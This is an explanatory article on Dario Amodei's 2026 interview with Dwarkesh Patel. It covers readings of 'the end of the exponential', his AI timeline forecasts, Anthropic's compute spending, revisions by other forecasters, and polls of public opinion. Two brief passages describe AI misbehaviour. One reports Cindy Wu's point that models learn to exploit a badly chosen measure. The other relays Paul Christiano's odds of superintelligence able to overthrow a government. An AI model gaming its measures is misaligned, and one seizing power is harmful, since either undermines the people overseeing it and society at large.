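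Others did not think the word "end" needed interpreting. One long point-by-point commentary on the interview treats the phrase as a claim about timelines, as Patel had, and this reading loses little of Amodei's meaning.

### Readers who objected to the phrase

One programmer discussing the interview online asked whether "the end of the exponential" was an established expression and said it made no mathematical sense to them. The closest sensible meaning they could find was the end of the exponential part of an S-curve, which they thought was obviously not what Amodei meant. Another saw the talk of an end as a sign that it was not based on any model of real constraints.

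Several people in the same discussion argued that this kind of growth always flattens into an S-curve. They pointed out that the speed of commercial aircraft rose sharply and then levelled off, and that COVID-19 did not infect a trillion people, although its early spread looked exponential. They correctly read Amodei as expecting continued growth, and they thought he was wrong. But an article or summary that mentions only "Amodei", "exponential" and "levels off" can make their objection look like his forecast.

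One commenter compared the phrase to Francis Fukuyama's "end of history". On this reading, AI would solve all the useful problems and then run out of things worth doing. The commenter objected, citing the physicist David Deutsch, that each solution leads to new and better problems. Amodei had raised the question of diminishing returns himself, but not when explaining "the end of the exponential".

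### How translation changes the phrase

In English, an "end" can be a destination or a stopping point, and a translator often has to choose between them. The Chinese blogger Baoyu (宝玉 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈*) chose the first meaning two days after the interview. The wording of lzwjava's AI-generated Chinese page, *AI的指数级终结与未来风险*, leans toward a slowdown.

| Chinese wording | Literal translation | Kind of end |
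|---|---|---|
| 指数的终点 (Baoyu) | the end point of the exponential | a place one reaches |
| 指数级终结 (lzwjava, title) | exponential termination | something ceases |
| exponential 阶段的尾声 (lzwjava, text) | the closing part of the exponential phase | a period runs out |

Baoyu's word, 终点, is also the ordinary word for a finish line. That suits Amodei's meaning, and the summary goes straight on to the odds of a country of geniuses. The AI-generated title is odd because 指数级 usually describes how fast something grows, so the termination itself sounds exponential. The text suggests a slowdown mainly through the word "phase". It says Amodei believes that "we are approaching the closing part of the exponential phase of explosive capability growth", and a reader will naturally suppose that the next phase is slower. Yet the same paragraph says that training still brings smooth improvement and that the country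 of geniuses is very likely within ten years.

Japanese can mark a different distinction, between a slowdown that happens and one that somebody causes. The verb 減速する means to slow down, while 減速させる means to make something slow down. 東洋経済オンライン used the second form in its headline about Amodei's call that September for a deliberate slowdown, *｢われわれはAIモデルの能力向上ペースを減速させなければならない｣アンソロピックのアモデイCEOが警鐘* (2026). The quoted part means "We must slow the pace at which AI models' capabilities improve." With "we" as the subject, it is hard to read as a forecast that progress will fade. English uses "slow down" for both meanings. CBS News (2026) reported the same call under a headline in which "exponential" growth is a "warning sign that we need to slow down". "Need" makes the meaning fairly clear, but someone who had misunderstood the February phrase could take the new headline as confirmation.

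### Why the slowdown reading came easily

The most direct cause of the slowdown reading is that the phrase circulated without the interview. The episode's page, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, has the subtitle "That's why I'm sending this message of urgency", and its description begins with the country of geniuses being just a few years away. Those two lines give a good clue to the meaning, but feeds and search results often show only the title. Even the Feedbagel summary, which quotes both lines, includes nothing from the passage in which Amodei says that the exponential will continue.

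The same episode also circulated without the phrase in its title. StationLM's *Dario Amodei — The highest-stakes financial model in history* (2026) has the same date and covers the same interview, and its first listed insight is that "AI progress continues exponentially". This suggests that the title influenced what summarizers took away, though it is only one comparison. Stellar Moments understood Amodei well enough even with the phrase in its title, so the phrase made the mistake easier to make but not inevitable.

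The grammar of the phrase also encouraged people to read it as a slowdown. Inside AI companies, "the exponential" is a noun for a process that people talk about as if everyone knew it. Most other people know "exponential" as an adjective, so they supply a noun, usually "growth". They then read a statement about a position on a curve as a statement that the growth is over.

Even people who know the word "exponential" well can understand it differently. Four months before the interview, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) defined it as "number keeps going up faster". In exponential growth, the yearly gains get larger but the growth rate stays constant. Someone who takes "faster" to mean a rising growth rate will mistake steady exponential growth for acceleration.

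In Taiwan, the reporter Lin relayed a criticism of Amodei that has this problem (林, 2026, *AI指數級成長？*). Lin contrasted Amodei's June essay, which used "exponential" six times, with a document in which Anthropic said it had not seen AI itself drive a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The two are compatible, because a quantity can grow exponentially for decades without its growth rate ever doubling, but the report presents them as sharply opposed. The same confusion makes "the end of the exponential" sound like the moment when AI stops speeding up.

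Many readers also already knew an argument for a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes the slogan "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves). The post accepts that the slogan is technically true and gives the example of an epidemic, which spreads rapidly at first but can't keep doing so. In arguments about AI, people use the slogan to suggest that the curve will flatten *before* it reaches some alarming level. To someone who had followed those arguments, Amodei seemed to be conceding that point.

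Years of talk about AI hitting a wall had prepared people to read the phrase as a slowdown. Lin recalls that the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. In January, in an essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei had complained that every few months the public either became convinced of a wall or got excited about a breakthrough that would "fundamentally change the game". The phrase he used a month later fitted well with the belief in a wall.

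The phrase could also sound like a confession, and people usually find a statement more credible when it hurts the speaker. Patnaik argues that if anyone has an incentive to insist on continued growth, it is Amodei. RDCO's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), a company's notes on the interview, likewise calls the headline the opposite of what people would expect from a chief executive whose company's valuation depends on continued scaling. But the statement hurts Amodei only if it means a slowdown, so this can't be used as evidence that he meant one. If it means that superhuman AI is close, it helps Anthropic, and some commenters at The VC Corner dismissed Amodei's talk of AGI as marketing for that reason. RDCO also says he was complaining that people failed to see how close "a regime change" was, which hardly fits a confession of failure.

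The business coverage may have added to the impression of doubt. Fortune opened its report the next day with Anthropic's comparatively cautious spending and Amodei's explanation that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. His stated worry was about when the revenue would arrive, but a reader who had also seen "near the end" could conclude that he was limiting spending because the technology had little room left to improve.

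Finally, the best correction to the slowdown reading, Amodei's plain statement that the exponential will continue, comes in the last quarter of the 142-minute episode. A listener who stopped after an hour could have worked out what he meant from the discussion of when the country of geniuses might arrive, but would not have heard him say it outright.

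## Why does Amodei expect the end within a few years?

Patel asked Amodei this early in the interview, pointing out that someone else could look at the same progress and not expect a humanlike agent until 2035. Amodei said he was about 90 percent sure that a country of geniuses in a data center would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to three years.

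### The forecasts

Amodei made several other predictions in the same conversation.

| Forecast | When | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Country of geniuses | Within ten years | 90 percent |
| Country of geniuses | One to three years | About even odds |
| Software engineering done end to end by AI | One or two years | Confident, barring major shocks |
| Models that learn on the job | One or two years | "A good chance" |
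| Trillions of dollars in industry revenue | Before 2030 | "Hard for me to see" it not happening |
| Robotics transformed | A year or two after the country of geniuses | "Maybe" |

Amodei used "end-to-end software engineering" to mean the whole job, including setting the technical direction and understanding the context of the problem. Patel thought a model that could do all of that would already be AGI.

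Amodei split the remaining 10 percent into two equal parts. One is for shocks that could delay everything by a decade, such as turmoil inside several AI companies, or a war over Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. The other is for the possibility that models might not fully master tasks whose results are hard to verify. A computer can test a program by running it, but there is no such test for a plan to reach Mars, a novel, or a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR. In that case, models would still master everything a computer can check, but only part of the rest.

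Amodei's confidence rose as the interview went on. He raised his ten-year figure to "99%, 95%", and when discussing spending, he had "very high conviction" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a few years. His original, more cautious figures were even odds by early 2029 and 90 percent by early 2036, which leave a 40 percent chance that it arrives between those dates. So "near the end" meant that it might well arrive before 2030, with a large chance that it would take until some time in the 2030s.

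### Why he thinks existing methods will get there

Amodei's simplest argument is extrapolation. In his January essay, he recalled that three years earlier AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. He said some of the strongest engineers he had ever met now gave it almost all their coding. If the exponential continued, he wrote, AI would be better than humans "at essentially everything" within a few years at most.

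Much of the support for Amodei's timeline comes from reinforcement learning (RL). He believes that RL is scaling smoothly and moving from narrow to broad training material, as pre-training did. If he is right, AI companies already have the method. They still need to apply it to more kinds of tasks and pay for the compute, which would take years rather than decades.

The argument is weakest for tasks that a computer can't check. Patel suspected that Amodei's emphasis on verification meant he lacked faith in generalization, since people become good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that generalization was the reason he was "almost sure". He said Anthropic was already seeing skills carry over substantially from verifiable tasks to others, but he gave no example. The doubt is also larger than the 5 percent figure suggests, because his definition of powerful AI requires a model to be smarter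 than Nobel laureates and to write extremely good novels, and he named a CRISPR-like discovery and a novel as the kinds of work he was least sure about.

Patel then asked whether models could even automate software engineering without broad generalization. Patel said Amodei is a kind of software engineer whose work includes writing long memos about his vision. Amodei answered that such memos are part of running a company, not of software engineering. But later in the interview he included technical direction in the engineering job, which depends on the same kind of judgment as the memos.

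Amodei's other argument is that critics have repeatedly named something language models could not do, and larger models have then done it. People said that models could handle syntax but not meaning, or that they could not reason, and then the models became very good at code and mathematics. Patel wondered why this should be reassuring. He said that nobody was talking about learning on the job a few years ago, and that once companies solve it, people may notice another missing piece of human intelligence. Amodei thought the record supported his view, though he granted that some barriers are real, such as the need for data.

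The record is a good reason not to treat any newly named barrier as permanent. It's less useful for a forecast of one to three years, because a temporary barrier can last longer than that.

### AI that builds its successor

In the January essay, Amodei said that extrapolation probably underestimates the pace, because AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next models. He thought this loop might be "only 1–2 years away" from one generation of AI building the next autonomously. In May, his co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that he had reluctantly come to a similar view. He now expected AI to take over AI research completely, and he wasn't sure society was ready.

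A month after the essay, Amodei told Patel that coding models were making the company's work only about 15 to 20 percent faster. The two statements can be reconciled with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that he mentioned in the interview. Suppose AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it in no time at all, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

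S = 1 / (1 − p)

With p at 15 percent, the work goes about 1.18 times as fast. It goes twice as fast at 50 percent, 10 times as fast at 90 percent, and 100 times as fast at 99 percent. Most of the gain comes at the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that were holding up the others. A modest effect in February 2026 was therefore compatible with a dramatic one a year or two later. But those last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, and a small speed-up gives little information about how long automating them will take.

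### Do models need to learn on the job?

Patel expected a longer wait mainly because models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after their training ends. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) calls this lack "a huge bottleneck". Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his podcast, for example to clean up transcripts and find good clips. He said in the interview that models did such work at perhaps seven out of ten, and that he couldn't coach them to improve as he could a new employee. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he asked when an AI would be able to do that.

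Amodei thought models might not need to learn that way. Training already gives them far broader knowledge than any person has. He said they know more than he does about the samurai, baseball and low-pass filters. They can pick up the rest from their context, the text a model can take into account at once. A million tokens (words or pieces of words) would take a person days or weeks to read. An engineer might need six months to learn a company's codebase, but a model can simply read it.

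Patel answered that code is unusual because the codebase is a written memory of the job, and few other occupations have one. Amodei's description of an AI video editor partly addresses this objection. The system would watch the earlier interviews, read what people said about them on Twitter, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. This would cover what people have written down or can explain, but it would help less with taste that an editor picks up without anyone putting it into words.

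Enough experience may also not fit in a model's context window. If a million tokens equals one or two weeks of reading, six months on the job would take roughly 13 to 26 million. Patel pointed out that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range. He also said that users found models less capable when the context was very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Models may do badly with long texts because they trained on shorter ones, and companies also need enough memory to serve long contexts to customers. He said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

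Amodei put the AI video editor on the same schedule as the country of geniuses, so Patel can check this forecast for himself. It had not come true by late November, though its deadline was still more than two years away. "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor," Patel said of OpenAI's GPT-6 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### Capability and diffusion

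Amodei says diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, is why models have not changed the economy more despite the capabilities he attributes to them. He treats diffusion as a second curve behind capability and says it is also fast, but "not infinitely fast".

Patel called diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He said people blame slow adoption when a model can't do a job. He argued that an AI should be easier to hire than a person, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies. An employer who has vetted one copy can also hire as many more as they like. Employers hire people all the time, even though that is slower and riskier.

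Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A developer at a large company can install it as easily as one at a startup, but the large company typically adopts it many months later. Its leaders must be convinced that the tool is worth $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Since both companies get the same product, the delay can't come from a weakness in the model. Amodei denied using diffusion to hide such weaknesses, and said he didn't believe AI was "basically at AGI".

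The example shows that diffusion takes time, but it doesn't rebut Patel's complaint about his own work. Patel was eager to use the models and had already spent hours on them, but they still fell short. Slow adoption and model shortcomings can both delay change, so explaining why a particular job hasn't changed requires finding out which one applies.

Amodei was already making the argument about diffusion in 2023, so he at least didn't invent it to excuse a failed forecast. In the interview that Patel published as *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he described "mysterious frictions" that simple economic models leave out. He said that a chatbot might in principle do everything a customer service department does, but that fitting it into the company's work was a separate problem.

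### Why not buy more compute?

Patel also questioned whether Anthropic's spending matched Amodei's beliefs. He argued that a true country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected one within three years should buy every chip it could get. Yet Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors.

Amodei replied that a company has to order data centers a year or two before it can use them, so early in 2026 he had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years at that rate would take it to $1 trillion. On that basis, he could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total commitment of $5 trillion. The table compares that order with what might happen.

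| Revenue growth | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Shortfall on a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Eightfold in 2027 | $100 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even with $800 billion in revenue, Amodei said, "there's no force on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold growth, though very fast, would still bankrupt it. So he bought less compute than the most optimistic forecast called for, and accepted the risk of having too little to serve all his customers.

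The $800 billion case is somewhat exaggerated, because it assumes that the company spends all its expected revenue on compute. In another example from the interview, Amodei supposed that $100 billion of compute would bring in $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion would order about $667 billion of compute and would make a profit on revenue of $800 billion. But the main argument still holds, because fivefold growth would leave the company about $417 billion short in a single year, and a year's delay would leave it about $567 billion short.

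A blogger who went through the interview point by point added that a company that buys too much compute is ruined only if it can't resell the excess at a good enough price. But reselling would be hardest in the case Amodei fears, because disappointing demand for AI would probably affect his competitors too.

Patel objected that banks and drug companies might be slow to hire the geniuses, but the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. He said he would gladly buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of them. Amodei asked what would happen if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. He added that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that he projected the industry would be spending trillions a year by 2028 or 2029.

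Anthropic can be cautious about buying data centers even if Amodei believes his own forecast. A buyer needs to know the year, and Amodei was only about 50 percent sure of a two-year period. His 90 percent confidence covers ten years, which is far too long to guide an order that can bankrupt the company if revenue comes twelve months late. Anthropic's caution is consistent with the odds he gave at the start, though it's harder to reconcile with his later "very high conviction".

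### Do the forecasts fit together?

Patel said that Amodei's outlook seemed compatible with the view that AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei replied, "That's just not my view." In the slowest case he found plausible, the country of geniuses would arrive in 2028. Industry revenue would be in the low hundreds of billions of dollars that year and reach the trillions two years later.

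His other figures allow for a much slower timeline. He gave only even odds that the geniuses would arrive by early 2029, and said the revenue might follow one or two years later, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. If trillions in revenue depended on the geniuses arriving first, the chance of seeing it before 2030 would be no better than even. His confidence makes more sense if the revenue can come earlier, and he did say at another point that existing methods would be enough to generate trillions, even if some gaps in ability remained.

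The blogger's larger criticism was that Amodei's forecasts of impact have always fallen well short of what his forecasts of capability imply. Amodei expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses" and the economy to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. That growth would be extraordinary, but it looks modest for AI that capable.

Medicine is Amodei's best example of why AI's benefits would lag behind its capabilities. Even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, someone would have to manufacture the drugs, get them approved and deliver them. COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, by his account, and polio still survives in some remote places after 50 years of vaccination. Patel objected that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so better drugs would remove much of the delay. Amodei agreed that trials would go much faster.

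These examples explain slow progress where physical work and regulation limit the speed. They explain less about software, finance, design and research, where AI geniuses could do nearly all the work on a computer. Amodei never showed how he got from the definition of powerful AI to 10 or 20 percent growth, so the criticism still holds. He may be underestimating the impact of powerful AI or overestimating how soon it will arrive.

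### His forecasting record

Amodei made his best-known successful prediction in 2023. He said that a model that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" through an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years, unless companies or governments slowed development for safety. In 2026, Patel told him, "You were right," but was disappointed because he had assumed such a system would automate much of white-collar work.

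Amodei warned Patel in 2023 that a model at this level might not take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He explained that AI research needs something that helps the thousand best experts, and a model that is better than the average person at everything might not do that. He deserves credit for separating conversational ability from economic value, but his forecast was vague because he didn't say who would judge the conversation or how. The blogger could very easily tell the models from people, but agreed that the models could converse at least as well on most topics.

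Other remarks from 2023 turned out less well. Amodei suspected that several further thresholds, including AI that takes over research from humans and AI as productive as an average worker, would "all come within a few years". By February 2026 AI had reached neither. Patel also asked why models that had memorized so much had not connected any of it to make a discovery. Amodei replied that they were "just on the cusp" of doing so, and he thought biology was especially suited to it. Patel recalled the question in November 2026 and said that AI was now making such connections on a large scale, but in mathematics.

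The most disputed prediction concerns code. In 2025, by his own account, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the lines of code in three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and among many of its customers, and that people had misunderstood what it meant. He described a long series of steps:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the code, and then all of it.
2. AI does 90 percent of the engineers' tasks from start to finish, and then all the tasks they have today.
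3. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

He had predicted only the beginning of the first step, and critics had heard the last.

This is a fair complaint about people who expected mass layoffs, but it doesn't make the forecast correct. When Amodei repeated the prediction, he was talking about lines of code in general, not just those at Anthropic. The blogger called it "clearly wrong" and thought Amodei had overestimated how fast the tools would spread, but considered it less wrong than the forecasts of people who had expected little from AI coding. The blogger added that Amodei would have looked excellent if he had said two years. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, a weaker claim about a much smaller group.

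The date Amodei predicted for the country of geniuses is close. He told Patel he had a hunch it would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. Patel noted that Anthropic had officially predicted late 2026 or early 2027. On this record, Amodei has a good sense of what models will be able to do next, but tends to expect them to do it widely sooner than they do. That is a reason to take his even odds seriously, and to think the later part of the period more likely than the earlier.

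### How other forecasts have moved

Patel has since come much closer to Amodei's view. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it plausible in 2027.

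The speed of progress in mathematics changed his mind, though he still thought that models could not learn on the job and were worse than people at almost everything. Within a few years, AI had gone from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that AI research suits such systems even better. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof alone may not give them much of it, whereas an AI company is content with any method that measurably improves its models. AI that was good at this one kind of work could compress all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting systems would have the abilities that today's models lack.

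A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, because models learn to exploit a badly chosen measure. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to work well for many other things. So Patel has adopted the argument from Amodei's January essay that AI will build its successor, but he still doubts whether existing methods could reach the goal directly.

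The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, also shortened its forecasts in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

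The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

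METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research influenced Lifland and colleagues most. Even on its most aggressive settings, their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Such a surprise justifies a big revision, but it also casts doubt on the model. They supplemented the model with simple extrapolations. Most of these put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, and one put it in mid-2028. They published quickly because of the urgency, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

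Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed with the direction of these changes but not their extent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as expected rather than possible. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1-in-3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down, according to a summary by Patel that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

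Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who also took part in the discussion, thought it more than 50 percent likely.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without more chips or new data from the outside world. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has fully automated AI research, progress will probably accelerate a lot. In the scenario they discussed, better AI makes better use of the same computers to produce still better AI, and this continues through many powers of ten before it fades. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that scenario a high probability. Amodei's February forecast didn't depend on such a strong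 effect, because he thought ordinary scaling might be enough. In September, he said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

Erdil disagrees most sharply with the forecast Amodei considered safest. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, so he puts the chance of it by early 2036 below 50%. Full automation may well be a stricter standard than a country of geniuses, whose members have no bodies and work through computers. Still, Amodei told Patel it was "crazy" to say the geniuses wouldn't arrive by 2035, and that in a sane world that view would be outside the mainstream.

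## Has the public failed to notice, as Amodei says?

Amodei told Patel that what had surprised him most in the three years between their long interviews was "the lack of public recognition" of how close the end of the exponential was. He found it "absolutely wild" that people "within the bubble and outside the bubble", meaning inside and outside the AI industry, still talked about "the same tired, old hot-button political issues". He didn't say which issues. He had made a similar complaint about US policymakers in his January essay, writing that some denied AI posed any risks, when they weren't "distracted entirely by the usual tired old hot-button issues".

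Near the end of the interview, Patel asked what a future historian of AI would be most likely to miss. Amodei's first answer was how little the outside world had understood "at every moment of this exponential". He said that anything that has happened looks inevitable afterwards, so readers will struggle to imagine people betting on it while the world around them was "not acting on that at all". AI might be a year or two from the goal, he said, yet "the average person on the street has no idea". He said he was trying to change that through his long essays and by talking to policymakers. He even thought that people in rural areas might miss the arrival itself.

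Later that month, speaking to the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, he compared AI to a tsunami close enough to see on the horizon, which people were explaining away as "just a trick of the light". He also said that technical work on controlling AI had gone a little better than he expected, and public awareness a little worse (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

Amodei makes different accusations in these remarks. He says that the person on the street has no idea, but that the people watching the tsunami have seen it and deny it. Surveys can test both claims fairly directly. His complaint that nobody is acting is harder to assess, because someone who agrees with him about what is coming may still see nothing useful to do about it.

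### Why would people miss it?

In January, Amodei had blamed the public's swings between believing that AI has hit a wall and getting excited about the latest breakthrough. That describes investors and commentators better than it does the general public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported in April 2026 that viral essays about AI had in some cases moved markets, and that software companies had lost $2 trillion in value in ten weeks as investors realized which human tasks the latest models might take over.

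Public opinion moves more slowly. Gallup (2026) found that Americans cooled toward AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it, with the sharpest change among young adults. The poll measured how much people like AI, not what they think it can do, but the change it found hardly resembles a swing every few months.

In June, Amodei gave a simpler explanation. He said that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency", while he was looking at where the curve was going. He conceded that good policy had been difficult even for those willing to act, since nobody knew exactly what form the effects would take.

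Psychologists have studied a related error, exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the beginning of an exponential series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below 10 percent of the correct value. On the doubling curve used earlier, that would mean an estimate below about 102 for year 10, when the correct value is 1,024. The error grew with the growth rate. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved the answers.

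Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast had more success with instructions. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020) reports three studies they ran in the United States in late March 2020, while cases were multiplying. In the first, participants perceived the virus's growth as roughly linear. In the other two, telling people to avoid this mistake raised their estimates of the growth, which in turn increased their support for social distancing.

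These results may not carry over to AI. The participants were judging a quantity they could count, and there is no comparable unit for measuring a model's general ability. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants were also asked to continue a pattern, while people who doubt forecasts like Amodei's often doubt that the pattern will continue.

Forecasts of a measurable quantity allow a rough test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast METR's time horizon. This version of the measure requires a model to succeed at 80 percent of tasks rather than half. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. These are the median answers:

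| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The public expected the horizon to double by the end of the year, almost as much growth as the experts expected. But it expected the rise from three hours to eight to take about another decade. Exponential growth bias can't explain so late a date, because even someone who drew a straight line, adding 1.5 hours about every eight months, would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029. Either the typical member of the public expected progress to slow sharply, or many people answered the two questions without connecting them.

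The experts' forecasts were cautious too. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and not far below the experts'.

### What people have heard, and what they fear

Almost every American adult has heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, the week after the interview came out, and found that 96 percent had heard or read at least a little about AI and 48 percent had heard a lot.

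| Year | Heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 33% |
| 2024 | 40% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| 2026 | 48% |

The share who had heard a lot rose by seven points a year until 2025 and then almost stopped rising. Pew removed the question's short introduction in 2026, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they don't show public attention speeding up along with the technology. About half of adults didn't use chatbots, and many of them would have had little direct experience of the models' improvement.

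People also worried about AI before Amodei complained that they weren't paying attention. YouGov (2026) polled Americans from 13 February, the day of the interview, to 16 February. Most said AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 58 percent had little or no trust in it. In a June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

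People can have such worries without believing that expert-level AI is near. Someone can expect chatbots that handle customer complaints to cause job losses without imagining a machine that outperforms Nobel laureates. Most of YouGov's respondents also thought companies were investing too much in AI. Someone who expected a country of geniuses by 2029 probably wouldn't think this unless they disapproved of building one.

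Many people have noticed the pace, though. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in March, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that opinions of how fast AI was advancing tended to be negative, even among younger adults. These people had seen that AI was moving quickly and didn't like it, which is different from the ignorance Amodei described. But people can be surprised by AI's progress over the last three years and still expect little more in the next three.

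### How soon do people expect expert-level AI?

One survey contradicts Amodei outright. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, taken in the autumn before the interview. It found that 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years, or by about October 2027. Amodei gave only even odds of a country of geniuses by early 2029. If the survey is right, nearly half the public was at least as bullish as he was.

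There are reasons to discount the figure. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so it benefits if the public thinks such AI is imminent. The questionnaire may also have influenced the answers. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, respondents first read a description of expert-level AI that would run scientific projects from start to finish, treat patients as well as specialist doctors do, and carry out business plans lasting several years. They also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on it. Someone who had never thought about the subject could reasonably infer that such AI was coming soon. The first possible answer was "already exists", so some of the 49 percent may have been thinking of the chatbots they already used.

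A few weeks later, a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults suggested nearly the opposite. Android Central reported that 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". That AI could match experts without surpassing them partly explains the difference, but very few of Bryson Gillette's respondents said that superhuman AI would never arrive, and about half expected it within five years. Many people evidently had no settled opinion and were swayed by how each pollster worded the question.

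In another poll, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with that of 13 public figures and with their own. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of the 14 whom more people rated above AI than below it. So more Americans rated themselves below AI than above it, even though most doubted it would ever surpass human intelligence.

Predicting an early date isn't good evidence that people have been following AI either. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey, taken some years before ChatGPT, in which Americans gave even odds that machines would outperform typical people at almost all economically important work by 2026. AI researchers expected it much later. The public's guess now looks closer to Amodei's than the researchers' does, but most respondents can't have been extrapolating scaling laws, which few people had heard of. Respondents with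 degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates than the rest.

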